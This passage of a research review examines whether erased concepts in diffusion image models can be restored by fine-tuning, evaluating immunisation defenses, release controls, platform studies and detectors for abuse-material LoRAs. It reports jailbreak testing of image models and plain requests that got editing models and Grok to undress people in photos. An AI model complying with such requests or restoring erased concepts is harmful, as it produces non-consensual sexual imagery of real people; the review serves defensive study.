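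The first row shows another weakness of setting these weights to zero. With a weight of 0, the denoiser predicts no noise in the concept's direction, so it treats all the noise there as part of the picture. The concept hasn't disappeared, and further training on any material will teach the model to remove noise in that direction again.

The second part of the theory says that weights move further in directions where the pictures vary little. The example confirms this, since 1.29 is more than 0.71. The printed limit is twice too large, however:

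‖P_C·ΔW‖ ≥ 2√(1 − α) · √γ / (α·λ + 1 − α)

ΔW is the change in the weights and λ is the largest variance within C. With a single direction, γ is 1. For a variance of 1 and α = 0.5, the formula gives a minimum change of 1.41, but the best weight is only 0.71 away. The proof in the appendix has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator, which gives the correct value. Even with this correction, the limit applies only to a step of the ideal length along the gradient, although the paper states that it applies to every possible update.

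Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear models. The theory is useful for showing that when an edit makes the denoiser worse at its ordinary task, later training can reduce the error by reversing the edit, which is close to what Kim and colleagues found with drawings. Whether the concept comes back then depends on what else the reversal restores. Suriyakumar and colleagues' own results for UCE also weigh against the claim that resurgence is inevitable, since LoRA training on other celebrities brought back none of the erased faces.

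## Can a model be trained to resist re-insertion?

UCE's erasure survived training on other celebrities' faces, although UCE was not designed to do so. AdvUnlearn, the method presented in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), trains models to resist hostile prompts, but not fine-tuning. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that models edited with such attack-resistant methods still relearned their erased concepts when fine-tuned on them.

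Immunisation trains a model to resist fine-tuning. Before releasing the model, the provider simulates someone fine-tuning it on a concept, then changes the weights so that such fine-tuning works poorly. Zheng and Yeh proposed this method, called IMMA, in 2023. They contrast it with tools such as Glaze and MIST, which slightly alter an artist's pictures so that training on them fails. Those tools require the artist to treat each picture before publishing it, whereas immunisation leaves the work to the provider.

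### One round of IMMA

IMMA solves two problems, one inside the other:

maximise over θ: L(x_I, c; θ, φ\*), where φ\* is the φ that minimises L(x_A, c; θ, φ)

L is the usual noise-prediction error, and c is the encoded name of the concept. θ denotes the weights the provider will release, and φ denotes the parameters that the simulated fine-tuning changes, such as the two thin matrices of a LoRA. The inner problem is ordinary fine-tuning on pictures x_A of the concept. The outer problem is to find released weights that keep the error large on other pictures of the concept, x_I, even after fine-tuning has minimized the error on x_A.

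Solving the inner problem properly would take a complete fine-tuning run for every change to θ. Zheng and Yeh replace it with a single gradient step, so each round consists of two updates:

φ ← φ − β∇_φ L(x_A, c; θ, φ)

θ ← θ + α∇_θ L(x_I, c; θ, φ)

The first update lowers the error, as in any training. The second has a plus sign, so it raises the error, and it changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the text influences the image.

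Suppose a model has one released weight, θ = 2, and fine-tuning adds one number, φ, which starts at 0. The model draws a parachute when θφ equals 1, so the error is (θφ − 1)². The first update, with a step size of 0.1, raises φ to 0.4 and reduces the error from 1 to 0.04. The gradient for θ is now −0.16. The second update, with a step size of 0.5, changes θ in the direction that increases the error, lowering θ to 1.92 and raising the error to 0.054.

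Suppose that many such rounds bring θ down to 0.5. Someone who downloads the model and starts again from φ = 0 needs 45 steps to bring θφ to at least 0.9, compared with two steps at the original weight. Training still brings the parachute back eventually, because φ only has to reach 2 instead of 0.5. If θ also helps to draw kites, the immunisation changes how the model draws them.

Zheng and Yeh found that later fine-tuning could still learn the concept if they left out either of two details of the procedure. First, φ continues from its value in the previous round instead of starting afresh, because one inner step per round is very little training. Second, when a fine-tuning method also changes the model's own weights, IMMA copies the changed values into θ before the second update. Zheng and Yeh also tried the outer step alone, raising the error on pictures of the concept. This damaged the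 model so much that it gave poor pictures even when they fine-tuned it on a different subject.

### Ten erased objects

The main test combined IMMA with erasure. Zheng and Yeh took models from which ESD had erased one of the ten Imagenette objects and immunised each model with 20 pictures of its erased object, which the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated. They then trained a LoRA on 20 different pictures of the same object and compared the result with LoRA training on the erased model without IMMA. Each accuracy comes from 500 generated pictures. Some of the results, in per cent:

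| Erased object | After erasure | After LoRA, without IMMA | After LoRA, with IMMA | Other nine objects, before IMMA | Other nine objects, after IMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 2.0 | 91.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 58.9 |
| French horn | 0.2 | 80.2 | 0.4 | 64.9 | 57.6 |
| Church | 5.6 | 73.4 | 11.8 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| Garbage truck | 3.0 | 40.8 | 7.6 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| Cassette player | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 72.0 | 46.4 |
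| Average of all ten | 1.3 | 45.5 | 2.2 | 70.6 | 49.3 |

Without IMMA, three passes over the 20 pictures raised the average from 1.3% to 45.5%; with it, the average reached only 2.2%. IMMA worked most clearly on the parachute, which the same LoRA training brought back in 91% of pictures from the ordinary model and in none from the immunised one. The cassette player barely returned even without IMMA, so its result is almost no evidence of whether IMMA works.

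Immunising the model against one object reduced its average accuracy on the nine objects not targeted for removal from 70.6% to 49.3%, which Zheng and Yeh acknowledge as a limitation. The loss ranged from 7.3 points when the target was the French horn to 38.3 points, more than half of the model's accuracy, when it was the garbage truck.

The immunised models became worse at drawing other objects too, but for most objects this general decline can't fully explain the resistance to relearning, because accuracy on other objects fell by about a third while relearning fell by about 95%. The decline is a more serious concern for the garbage truck, where accuracy on other objects fell by 60% and relearning by 81%.

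Painters' styles gave weaker results, at least by the measure that Zheng and Yeh use, the similarity gap ratio:

SGR = (similarity without IMMA − similarity with IMMA) / similarity without IMMA

The ratio is the percentage by which IMMA lowers the similarity between generated pictures and reference pictures of the concept, given the same fine-tuning. If the similarity is 0.8 without IMMA and 0.6 with it, the ratio is 25%. Measured with DINO features, the ratio averaged about 42% for the ten objects and 24% for eight artists. These reductions are partial, and a similarity score doesn't show when viewers stop recognising a Monet. In a user study, all 30 participants preferred the pictures made without IMMA, but the question combined likeness with image quality, so a blurred picture that imitated the style well would also have lost.

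The group also tested nudity. After they trained a LoRA to bring it back, a detector found about 60% fewer instances with the erased model than with the original Stable Diffusion, and about 80% fewer with the model that had been both erased and immunised, so IMMA roughly halved the number that remained after erasure alone.

### The harder case of DreamBooth

Immunisation can also protect a model that nobody has edited, for instance against learning a particular person's face or a particular object. Zheng and Yeh tried this with ten subjects, among them a car, a castle and a purse, and with three ways of adding them. Before each test they immunised the model against the method they were about to use. The average gap ratios, in per cent, were:

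| Fine-tuning method | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 9.1 | 36.6 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 6.6 | 27.7 |
| DreamBooth | 2.3 | 12.0 |

With DreamBooth, which trains all the denoiser's weights, pictures of two of the ten subjects, the chair and the lighthouse, resembled the references more with IMMA than without it. According to the appendix, DreamBooth had failed to learn these two subjects even without IMMA, so there was nothing for IMMA to prevent. Excluding them raises the average DINO ratio to about 18%, still only half the figure for textual inversion on the same eight subjects.

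The order of the methods makes sense because textual inversion can change only one embedding, so it can't easily avoid an obstacle in the cross-attention layers. DreamBooth can rewrite those layers and every other layer too. An immunised model therefore seems to offer the least protection against DreamBooth, the least restricted method, which anyone with the weights can use.

IMMA should make no noticeable difference to a user who teaches the model something permitted. Zheng and Yeh fine-tuned models with and without IMMA on other subjects and measured how similar the two sets of pictures were. For all ten subjects and all three fine-tuning methods, the two sets were more alike than those for the immunised subject. The protection is therefore selective, in that it affects other subjects less, but the comparison doesn't show that they were unaffected.

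### Protecting several concepts at once

A provider usually has more than one concept to keep out. IMMA can be run once for each concept, but each run makes the model worse at other subjects. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) therefore introduces MIMA, which treats all the concepts in every round.

MIMA makes one temporary copy of the model per concept and gives each copy one step of ordinary training on pictures of its concept. It then merges the copies into a single model, θ′. For the matrices W_K and W_V, which turn the text into keys and values, it uses the formula with which Custom Diffusion combines separately trained subjects. All other weights are simply averaged across the copies. Finally it changes the released weights to make the merged model worse at every concept:

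θ ← θ + α∇_θ (L(x₁, c₁; θ′) + L(x₂, c₂; θ′) + …)

Backpropagation runs through the merging and the temporary training steps, so the gradient includes the effect of changing θ on both.

For the test, UCE erased three objects at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a LoRA then tried to restore all three. There were three such groups. The comparison included two ways of stretching IMMA to several concepts, one that pools all the pictures and one that imitates Custom Diffusion. The averages, in per cent, were:

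| Preparation before LoRA | Erased objects after LoRA | The seven other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure only | 39.0 | 81.7 |
| IMMA on pooled pictures | 15.6 | 83.9 |
| IMMA imitating Custom Diffusion | 17.6 | 78.7 |
| MIMA | 1.4 | 77.1 |

The erased objects appeared in 1.9% of pictures before the LoRA training, and MIMA kept them at that level afterward. It lowered the score for the other objects by less than five points, compared with 21 points in the IMMA test. But the MIMA test started from UCE, which does less damage than ESD, the erasure method in the IMMA test, so MIMA doesn't account for all of the difference.

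The results also varied between groups of objects, which the averages don't show. In the first group, both extended versions of IMMA did almost as well as MIMA: the objects reappeared in 0.7% of pictures, compared with 0.0% for MIMA. In the second group, they reappeared in roughly a quarter of pictures with the IMMA versions and 0.2% with MIMA. Each figure comes from a single run with one fixed set of random numbers, and three groups are too few to estimate how often a provider would meet a bad case.

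UCE's edits hardly changed when other groups fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated pictures. But a LoRA trained on pictures of the erased objects brought them back (39.0% in the first row) about as readily as it did after ESD.

*GIFT* (2025), a later example of the same idea, immunises diffusion models against malicious fine-tuning and explicitly aims to retain safe concepts.

### Looking for a second valley

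IMMA and MIMA are designed to stop an attacker who has pictures of the concept. In resurgence, however, fine-tuning on other material is enough to bring an erased concept back. In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turn resurgence into a deliberate attack that needs no pictures of the erased concept, then look for an erasure method that withstands it.

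They argue that most erasure methods move the weights away from one low point of the training error without bringing them to another. Imagine a model with a single weight θ, whose error on ordinary pictures is (θ² − 1)², which is lowest at 1 and −1. The original model is at 1 and can produce pictures in Van Gogh's style. An erasure moves the weight to 0.5, and the style disappears. But the gradient there is −1.5, so training on any ordinary pictures with a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.65 and eventually back to 1. If the erasure had moved the weight to −1 instead, the gradient would be zero and the same training would leave it there.

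The method, called DiMUM, tries to reach such a second valley by teaching the model something else under the old name. It pairs prompts for Van Gogh's style with pictures in another style and trains on these pairs with the normal noise-prediction error. At the same time it trains on correctly captioned pictures of everything else:

L = β × error on the false pairs + error on the correct pairs

Both terms have a minimum that training can reach, whereas gradient ascent can keep raising the error indefinitely. Methods that train the model towards its own response to a different prompt do have a target, but Yuan and colleagues argue that this target makes little sense at low noise levels, where the picture already shows clearly what it depicts.

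The style-removal test used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 50 painting styles. DiMUM replaced Van Gogh's style with abstract art. The attack then trained the edited model on about 19,600 synthetic pictures in the other 49 styles. The table shows how often, in per cent, a classifier found Van Gogh's style after the attack, for different durations of erasure. Before the attack, the figure was 1% or less in every case.

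| Erasure method | Erasure of 1,000 steps | Erasure of 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100 | 98 |
| SalUn | 78 | 39 |
| SHS | 60 | 35 |
| DiMUM | 17 | 2 |

DiMUM did best and also had the best FID for the remaining styles. Longer training had nearly as large an effect on SalUn and SHS, which became much more durable. After 5,000 steps their figures were down to 9% and 12%, while ESD's remained at 91%. Suriyakumar and colleagues had found that fine-tuning brought back most celebrities erased with SHS. How fragile a method looks may depend partly on how long its users train the model with it.

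A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The group removed one class at a time from a small diffusion model that generates 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. They then trained the model for 60,000 steps on pictures of the other nine classes and recorded the highest share of generated pictures in which the removed class reappeared. Averaged over five classes, this share was 80% for SalUn and 52% for DiMUM after 10,000 steps of erasure, and 51% and 14% after 20,000. DiMUM therefore needed about half as much erasure training as SalUn for the same durability. With 40,000 steps, it reduced the share to below 6% for the three most persistent classes, birds, cats and deer.

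When the attacker had 9,000 pictures instead of 45,000, the average for DiMUM after 20,000 steps fell from 14% to 8%. Cats still came back in 20% of cases, so "irreversible" is too strong a word even for this attack.

That claim is much too strong if the attacker has pictures of the concept. In the miniature example, training on Van Gogh's paintings adds another term to the error, say (θ − 1)². The gradient at −1 is then −4 instead of zero, so one step moves the weight to −0.6, and further steps take it all the way to 1. The weight stays in the second valley only if the model is trained on other things. None of the fine-tuning sets in these experiments contained the erased class or style, so the results apply to resurgence and to attackers without suitable pictures, which are easy to find for a well-known painter.

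### An erasure kept in a separate part

To test whether fine-tuning cancels an erasure, Kim and colleagues took the erasure off before the training and put it back afterwards. They also propose this procedure, which they call Modular LoRA, as a safeguard:

W = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_new

W₀ are the original weights, ΔW_safe is the erasure and ΔW_new is the user's own LoRA, trained on W₀ alone.

Another experiment supports the idea that ordinary fine-tuning learns to cancel the erasure. The group trained a LoRA on five photographs of sneakers with the erasure in place, then attached it to the original model without the erasure. The combination produced harmful pictures in 62% of cases, compared with 32% for a sneaker LoRA trained separately from the erasure. Both LoRAs were trained on sneakers, so the subject of the photographs can't explain the difference. The first LoRA had apparently learned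 to reverse the erasure.

Besides the tests on Van Gogh and nudity, Kim and colleagues tried to suppress harmful content more generally. A classifier flagged 82.0% of the original model's pictures and 41.4% after erasure. Fine-tuning on harmless drawings with the erasure left on raised this to 66.6%. The modular procedure limited the rise to 48.7%, preventing about 70% of the relapse. In a separate DreamBooth test, it produced pictures that resembled the user's subject about as closely as those from full fine-tuning, so users have no obvious reason to refuse it.

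Kim and colleagues intended their method for companies that use their own machines to fine-tune models for customers, and for well-meaning users who don't know that training can undo an erasure. A company can attach the add-on itself every time. A user with the weights can leave it off and get the original model back without any fine-tuning, so a removable erasure is weaker than ESD against someone trying to restore the concept. Kim and colleagues call their method an intermediate solution.

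### How hard did anyone try?

The tests of IMMA were short. In three passes over 20 pictures, the model saw 60 pictures, counting repeats, and in the longest LoRA runs, of 20 passes, it saw 400. The gap for painters' styles stayed roughly constant over those runs. That is encouraging, since the gap might have begun to close if IMMA only delayed re-insertion, but the tests do not show what happens after 4,000 or 40,000 pictures. MIMA's results for styles come from 400 LoRA steps with four pictures each, and its results for personal subjects come from only 40 steps.

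The tests also provide little evidence about fine-tuning methods that the provider did not imitate. Zheng and Yeh immunised a model against DreamBooth and then used textual inversion on it, and also tried the reverse. The immunisation worked in both cases, but the only evidence is sample pictures. The evidence for MIMA is better, because its inner step uses the standard training error instead of copying a particular method, and they tested the same immunised weights against textual inversion, DreamBooth, DreamBooth with LoRA and Custom Diffusion. DINO similarity to the protected subjects fell by 14% to 29%, depending on the group of subjects. These figures are averages over the four methods, so a success against textual inversion could hide a failure against DreamBooth, and the IMMA results give reason to expect that pattern. Zheng and Yeh also chose MIMA's training settings to balance the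 same kinds of score that they report.

All these figures come from the groups that invented the methods. That matters more here than for most measurements, because a defence can only be judged by the strongest attack tried against it, and its developers have little reason to spend months attacking it. Casper and colleagues describe results from elsewhere, mostly from language models. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other people attacked the same kinds of defence, the best held for only several hundred steps, and those that lasted longer tended to considerably weaken the model's general abilities. The same was true of methods built specifically to withstand tampering.

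Image models may behave differently, but IMMA and MIMA were tested within, or not far beyond, the range in which those other defences still appeared to work. Casper and colleagues also note that a safeguard can resist one kind of tampering but fail against another, and that results depend heavily on the attack's settings. They suggest simulating a wider variety of attacks during immunisation and starting it earlier, perhaps during the model's initial training.

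### Is a higher price worth having?

Nobody in this literature has shown that a released model can be made safe against every later training run, and there is reason to doubt that anyone will, because whoever holds the weights can change all of them. They can even train a new model from scratch, so immunisation can at most make restoring a concept as hard as that. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and conclude that practical methods can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

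Whether the extra work deters someone depends on how determined they are. In the first miniature example, immunisation raised the number of steps from 2 to 45. The same increase would turn a five-minute fine-tuning job into one of nearly two hours. Someone who only wanted to try the idea out might give up, but a determined person would leave the computer running overnight. Casper and colleagues likewise point out that even if a model withstands thousands of steps of an actual attack, running them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

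The concept also has to be trained back in only once, because whoever does it can share the resulting weights or, more conveniently, a small LoRA file. This weakens the analogy with a door lock, which each burglar has to pick separately. Immunising Stable Diffusion 1.4 today would also leave existing copies unchanged, and anyone who wants a style that an older model already produces well can use that model.

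But most people who fine-tune a model are not attacking it. Someone who trains on pictures of their dog isn't trying to restore an erased concept and won't keep training until it returns, so even moderate resistance is as good as permanent for them. DiMUM's results are relevant to this group. Resistance to attackers who have no pictures of the concept would also have some value when such pictures are hard or dangerous to obtain, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much a lack of training data limits attackers.

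Immunisation takes the provider little computing time. IMMA took six minutes on one graphics processor, and MIMA, at 2.6 seconds per step, would need about 13 minutes for its 300 steps. The greater harm is to ordinary users, who get worse pictures of everything else. Losing 4.6 points of accuracy to keep three objects out might be acceptable if the provider has strong reasons to exclude them, but losing 20 points to exclude the single concept of a parachute would not be, especially if an outsider could then restore it in an evening.

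Independent testers could measure whether a particular immunisation method is worth the lost accuracy. They would fine-tune the immunised model and an ordinary erased one, with whatever methods they liked, and record how much computation and how many pictures each needed before the concept returned. A provider might reject a method that only doubled these requirements but accept one that multiplied them by a thousand. Most published experiments end while the immunised model is still resisting better than the ordinary one, so they don't show how much more computation or how many more pictures it would take to bring the concept back.

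## What can a provider still control once the weights are public?

Immunisation can make a concept harder to restore, but a provider that publishes its weights can't see who tries, withdraw the file or make anyone run a filter. It can set licence terms, ask websites to remove altered versions and help hosts recognise them, but these measures depend on other people's cooperation or on the courts.

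### What release gives up

Releasing a safer model doesn't stop people from using an older one if they want what the older one can do. In an Associated Press story on the LAION audit, carried by TRT World, Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said of an early version of Stable Diffusion, "We can't take that back," explaining that many people had it on their own computers. According to the Stanford auditors, this version was still the most popular model for generating explicit pictures, although newer versions had made that much harder.

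Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it couldn't fully withdraw its own open-weight models if someone found a vulnerability after release. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed several times, sometimes in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for the result.

Developers can easily leave out a model's filter. Stable Diffusion's is a separate program, so anyone who builds an application has to include it deliberately. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined how often developers do so on Spaces, pages on Hugging Face where visitors can run a model in their browser. On 25 June 2026, they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the source code of those that produce pictures or video. Only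 3% of these checked the output, mostly with Stable Diffusion's filter, and none checked the prompts or uploaded pictures. The review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so 3% is about 15.

The language model may have misread some of the code, and a code review can't show whether a model itself avoids producing certain pictures. But the figure suggests that filters disappear mainly through neglect. Most people who publish a demonstration probably don't want it to produce forbidden pictures, but they leave out the check because the demonstration works without it.

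A provider has the most control before it releases the weights, when it can still correct mistakes. Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which a provider first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and then adjusts its safeguards or plans.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

The provider of a hosted model can intervene at several points, even if customers can fine-tune the model. Suppose a provider has erased parachutes, and a customer uploads 20 photographs to train a LoRA. The provider can inspect the photographs first. After training, it can generate 500 pictures for the prompt "an image of a parachute" and measure target accuracy. If accuracy has risen from 2% to 40%, the provider can refuse to activate the LoRA, which never leaves its servers. If it activates the LoRA, it can still check every prompt and picture.

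The provider has to test the trained model as well as inspect the photographs, because inspection can't prevent resurgence. In the *Unstable Unlearning* experiments, fine-tuning on portraits of ten celebrities brought back the faces of a hundred others, and inspection would have found nothing wrong with those portraits. The provider can also keep the erasure in a separate add-on and attach it after every fine-tuning run, as Kim and colleagues propose.

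Hosting a model doesn't by itself make fine-tuning safe. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have used hosted models' fine-tuning services to undermine safeguards. Some operators also fail to use the control they have. In January 2026, users of the social network X got its hosted model, Grok, to undress women in photographs from other people's posts.

### What people make and share

Wagner and Cetinić studied CivitAI, a site where people share image models and pictures made with them. They used the site's API to collect data on 40.6 million pictures and 231,252 models published up to January 2025. Only 9,948 of the models were complete, and the other 221,304 were add-ons such as LoRAs and learned embeddings. The site had labelled 33,804 of the add-ons, or 15.3%, as imitating a real person.

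To find out whom these models imitated, the researchers extracted names from the file names and used three language models to identify each person. They kept an entry only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and adult performers were the second largest among women. The method can only identify people with a public record, so it provides little information about classmates, colleagues or former partners.

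The label shows that a model copies somebody's appearance, but not how people use it or whether the person agreed. The pictures on the site give some indication of how people use its models in general. The share of pictures that the site classified as unsuitable for general viewing rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Wagner and Cetinić caution that automatic classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men, but nothing suggests that this error grew enough to explain the increase.

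Some add-ons also contain the captions used to train them. Among the most-downloaded models with readable captions, about half had at least one sexual tag, and 5.6% had terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Not every creator chose these words, because many use a program to write their captions. The most common programs learned their vocabulary from an anime picture site with many explicit tags.

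Most erasure research used Stable Diffusion 1.4, but people now mostly modify other models. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hosting platform. Of those whose files or descriptions identified the base model, 68.7% were for FLUX models and 4.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A provider would therefore learn more about current use from experiments on FLUX than from another test on a model from 2022.

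Some modified models keep at least part of their safeguards. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 200 text-to-image models from Hugging Face with three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around safeguards). Many of the models still resisted to some degree, even without an added filter. Others were high-risk, including some that had looked harmless before testing. The group also found that automatic detectors considerably overestimate the danger, because they count pictures that are badly distorted or no longer show what the prompt requested. Much of the research on erasure relies only on detectors, so its counts may include these unusable pictures.

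### A plain request was enough

Unlike Han and colleagues, who used prompts designed to defeat safeguards, Bouchaud and Semenzin made a plain request of the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. They gave each model a computer-generated picture of a person and asked in one short sentence for the same picture with the person partly undressed. Seven of the nine produced it.

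The testers did not need to re-insert a concept. They did no training, learned no embedding and did not disguise the request. If a model does this as published, it makes no difference how well an erasure withstands fine-tuning. The test used only one prompt and one picture, so seven out of nine is not a failure rate for editing models in general, but it does show that the capability was easy to find in popular models. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* contrasts these models with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, hosted services with safeguards intended to block such requests.

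To find out what people want from these tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model that can also read images classified the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. They classed 73% (about 790) as sexual. Of these, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, usually a woman, and 6.7% (about 53) concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests involved someone recognisable, so most of the people pictured were not celebrities, and some may not have been real.

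Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual content. But the figure could also be too high. They did not record accounts, so a few people may have sent many of the requests, and someone who gets an error message is likely to reword the request and try again. People turned away by hosted services may also be more likely to look for a Space. The experiment shows that a good deal of demand for sexual content reaches ordinary editing tools, but not what share of all users it represents.

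### Recognising a harmful LoRA without making a picture

A host can check whether an uploaded LoRA draws parachutes by loading it and prompting for one. It can't run the same test for child sexual abuse material, because US law forbids generating such images for any purpose, including testing, according to an MIT press release, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. Uploaders' descriptions are a poor substitute for testing. Only 21% of the LoRAs in the survey by Africa and colleagues contained a detailed record of their training, and anyone can write a misleading description.

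Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, therefore examine the model's internal activations. Their method, Gaussian probing, has four steps:

1. Attach the LoRA to its base model and start with a latent of pure random noise, without a prompt.
2. Run the denoiser for several steps and record the activations of selected layers.
3. Repeat this with other random latents and average the activations over all steps and all starting points.
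4. Give the averages to a simple classifier, trained on LoRAs whose content is already known.

The program never turns a latent into a picture. As a formula, the averages are

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) · Σ_j (1/T) · Σ_t H_t(Δ, ν_j)

Here Δ is the LoRA, ν_j is one of m random latents, and H_t is the set of activations at step t of T. Suppose one activation has the values 1 and 3 over two steps from the first latent, and 2 and 6 from the second. The averages for the two latents are 2 and 4, so the entry for this activation is their mean, 3. If the entry would be 1 without the LoRA, the LoRA has changed how the model responds to noise. A LoRA trained on parachutes should change many activations in a characteristic pattern, which the classifier learns to recognise.

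To test the method on abuse material, the group compared LoRAs specialised for it with about 1,000 LoRAs from CivitAI, some harmless and some for adult content. Authorised organisations kept the illegal material and the LoRAs trained on it, and the researchers never possessed either. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, gives the highest miss rate at which a test of that size would still have a 5% chance of no misses.

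| Base model | Abuse LoRAs tested | Abuse LoRAs detected | Harmless LoRAs wrongly flagged | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | under 1% | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | under 1% | 8% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 74 | 74 | 4.2% | 4% |

The press release describes this as "100 percent accuracy", but the figure covers only the harmful LoRAs and not the false alarms, which matter a great deal to a large host. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 LoRAs in a month, and 100 of them are specialised for abuse. A detector that finds all 100 and wrongly flags 4.2% of the rest produces about 4,200 false alarms, so only one flag in 43 is correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about one in 11 would be correct. A host can use the method to decide which files to examine first, but can't treat a flag as proof.

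The detector also flagged about 2 to 4% of adult-content LoRAs. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that some of these may have been trained on abuse material, in which case they aren't false alarms. The researchers could use only four random latents per LoRA for FLUX.1, compared with 512 for the other two models, so its higher rate of false alarms might fall with more computation.

A detector that reads the weights directly can learn a misleading cue. On CivitAI, LoRAs for explicit content typically had twice the rank of harmless ones, so a classifier could partly rely on the size of the weight changes. The researchers rescaled the test files so that size gave no clue. They measured the effect with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen explicit LoRA above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The weight-based classifier's AUROC fell from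 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943.

Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found a way to analyze a LoRA's weights that ignores the size of the change they make. A LoRA adds B·A to a weight matrix. In the earlier example, B was the column (1, 2, 0) and A the row (0.1, 0, 0.3), so the change to the layer's output is a multiple of (1, 2, 0) for any input. Scaled to length 1, this direction is (0.45, 0.89, 0), and it stays the same if someone doubles the LoRA's strength. For a LoRA of higher rank, the method takes the direction of the strongest change, called the leading left singular vector. It collects these directions from the cross-attention layers and gives them to a classifier, without needing to run the image model.

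Despite the paper's title, the researchers didn't test the method on any LoRA for abuse material. They used the age of the people in harmless training pictures as a stand-in. On 300 LoRAs trained on synthetic faces, the method separated adults, youths and children with an AUROC of 0.993. On 627 LoRAs trained on birds, textures and other unrelated subjects, it never assigned one to an age group with more than 70% confidence.

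The method did less well when a LoRA showed its subject only in response to a secret word. AUROC averaged 0.83, with 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths. The paper compares the average with a chance level of 0.33, but chance for AUROC is 0.5. In another test, the training pictures showed both adults and children, and the classifier leaned towards "child" only when children made up more than about 55% of them. A LoRA trained on a smaller share of children could escape a detector that used this threshold.

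A LoRA trained on images of children also isn't necessarily harmful. Parents may train one on photographs of their children, and a detector of child subjects would correctly recognise that it depicts children. A useful detector has to find LoRAs that combine children and sexual content, and the age experiments don't show whether this method can.

Neither detector covers every way a model can become harmful. Gaussian probing detects direct training on forbidden material and isn't designed for a capability that arises when people combine or merge several files. It also wouldn't have found the seven editing models that complied with a plain request, because a detector of harmful LoRAs doesn't examine what the base model could already do. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only one form of deliberate evasion. Africa and colleagues tested several more but withheld two that were moderately effective.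 In February 2026, *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* proposed combining several kinds of evidence, including the weights and the denoising process, but left the experiments to future work.

### Licences, takedowns and hosting platforms

A detector only helps if somebody acts on the result. Black Forest Labs says it monitors the open developer community for misuse, sends takedown requests to websites and businesses, and may ban users and developers who break its rules. It releases its most capable open-weight models under licences that prohibit unlawful use and require filters. A licence gives the company a legal claim against a business that uses one of its models to offer a nude-image service, but it has little effect on an anonymous person who runs the model at home, since the company won't learn of the breach.

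Licence conditions also vary within a single family of models. FLUX.2 [dev] and the klein models with 9 billion weights have a non-commercial licence. The klein models with 4 billion weights, which are the easiest to run on an ordinary computer, have the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use them for. Black Forest Labs reports that its klein models had the fewest vulnerabilities in tests before release. For the smallest models, the company relies more on how it trained them, because the licence doesn't require a filter.

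A platform can remove a file from its own site, but it can't delete copies on other platforms or private computers. CivitAI eventually banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors and reports that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a number equal to about 15% of the models of real people that Wagner and Cetinić had counted. The rest may still exist on private computers. But a ban makes such models harder to find, which matters for people who would use one if it appeared in a search but wouldn't make their own.

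Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Enforcement has relied heavily on complaints. When Transformer asked the company about the re-uploaded models for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?*, Hugging Face's head of communications invited people to report such content but did not say whether the company was looking for it itself.

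The letter published by the Joint Economic Committee refers to two later statements in which Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some editing-tool developers' use of safeguards, but said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. On 5 August 2026, AI Forensics' project page *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate pictures. The prototype tests each application rather than monitoring every request, so it doesn't refute the company's claim, but it does suggest that a host could find many of the worst applications without waiting for complaints.

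### Whom the law binds

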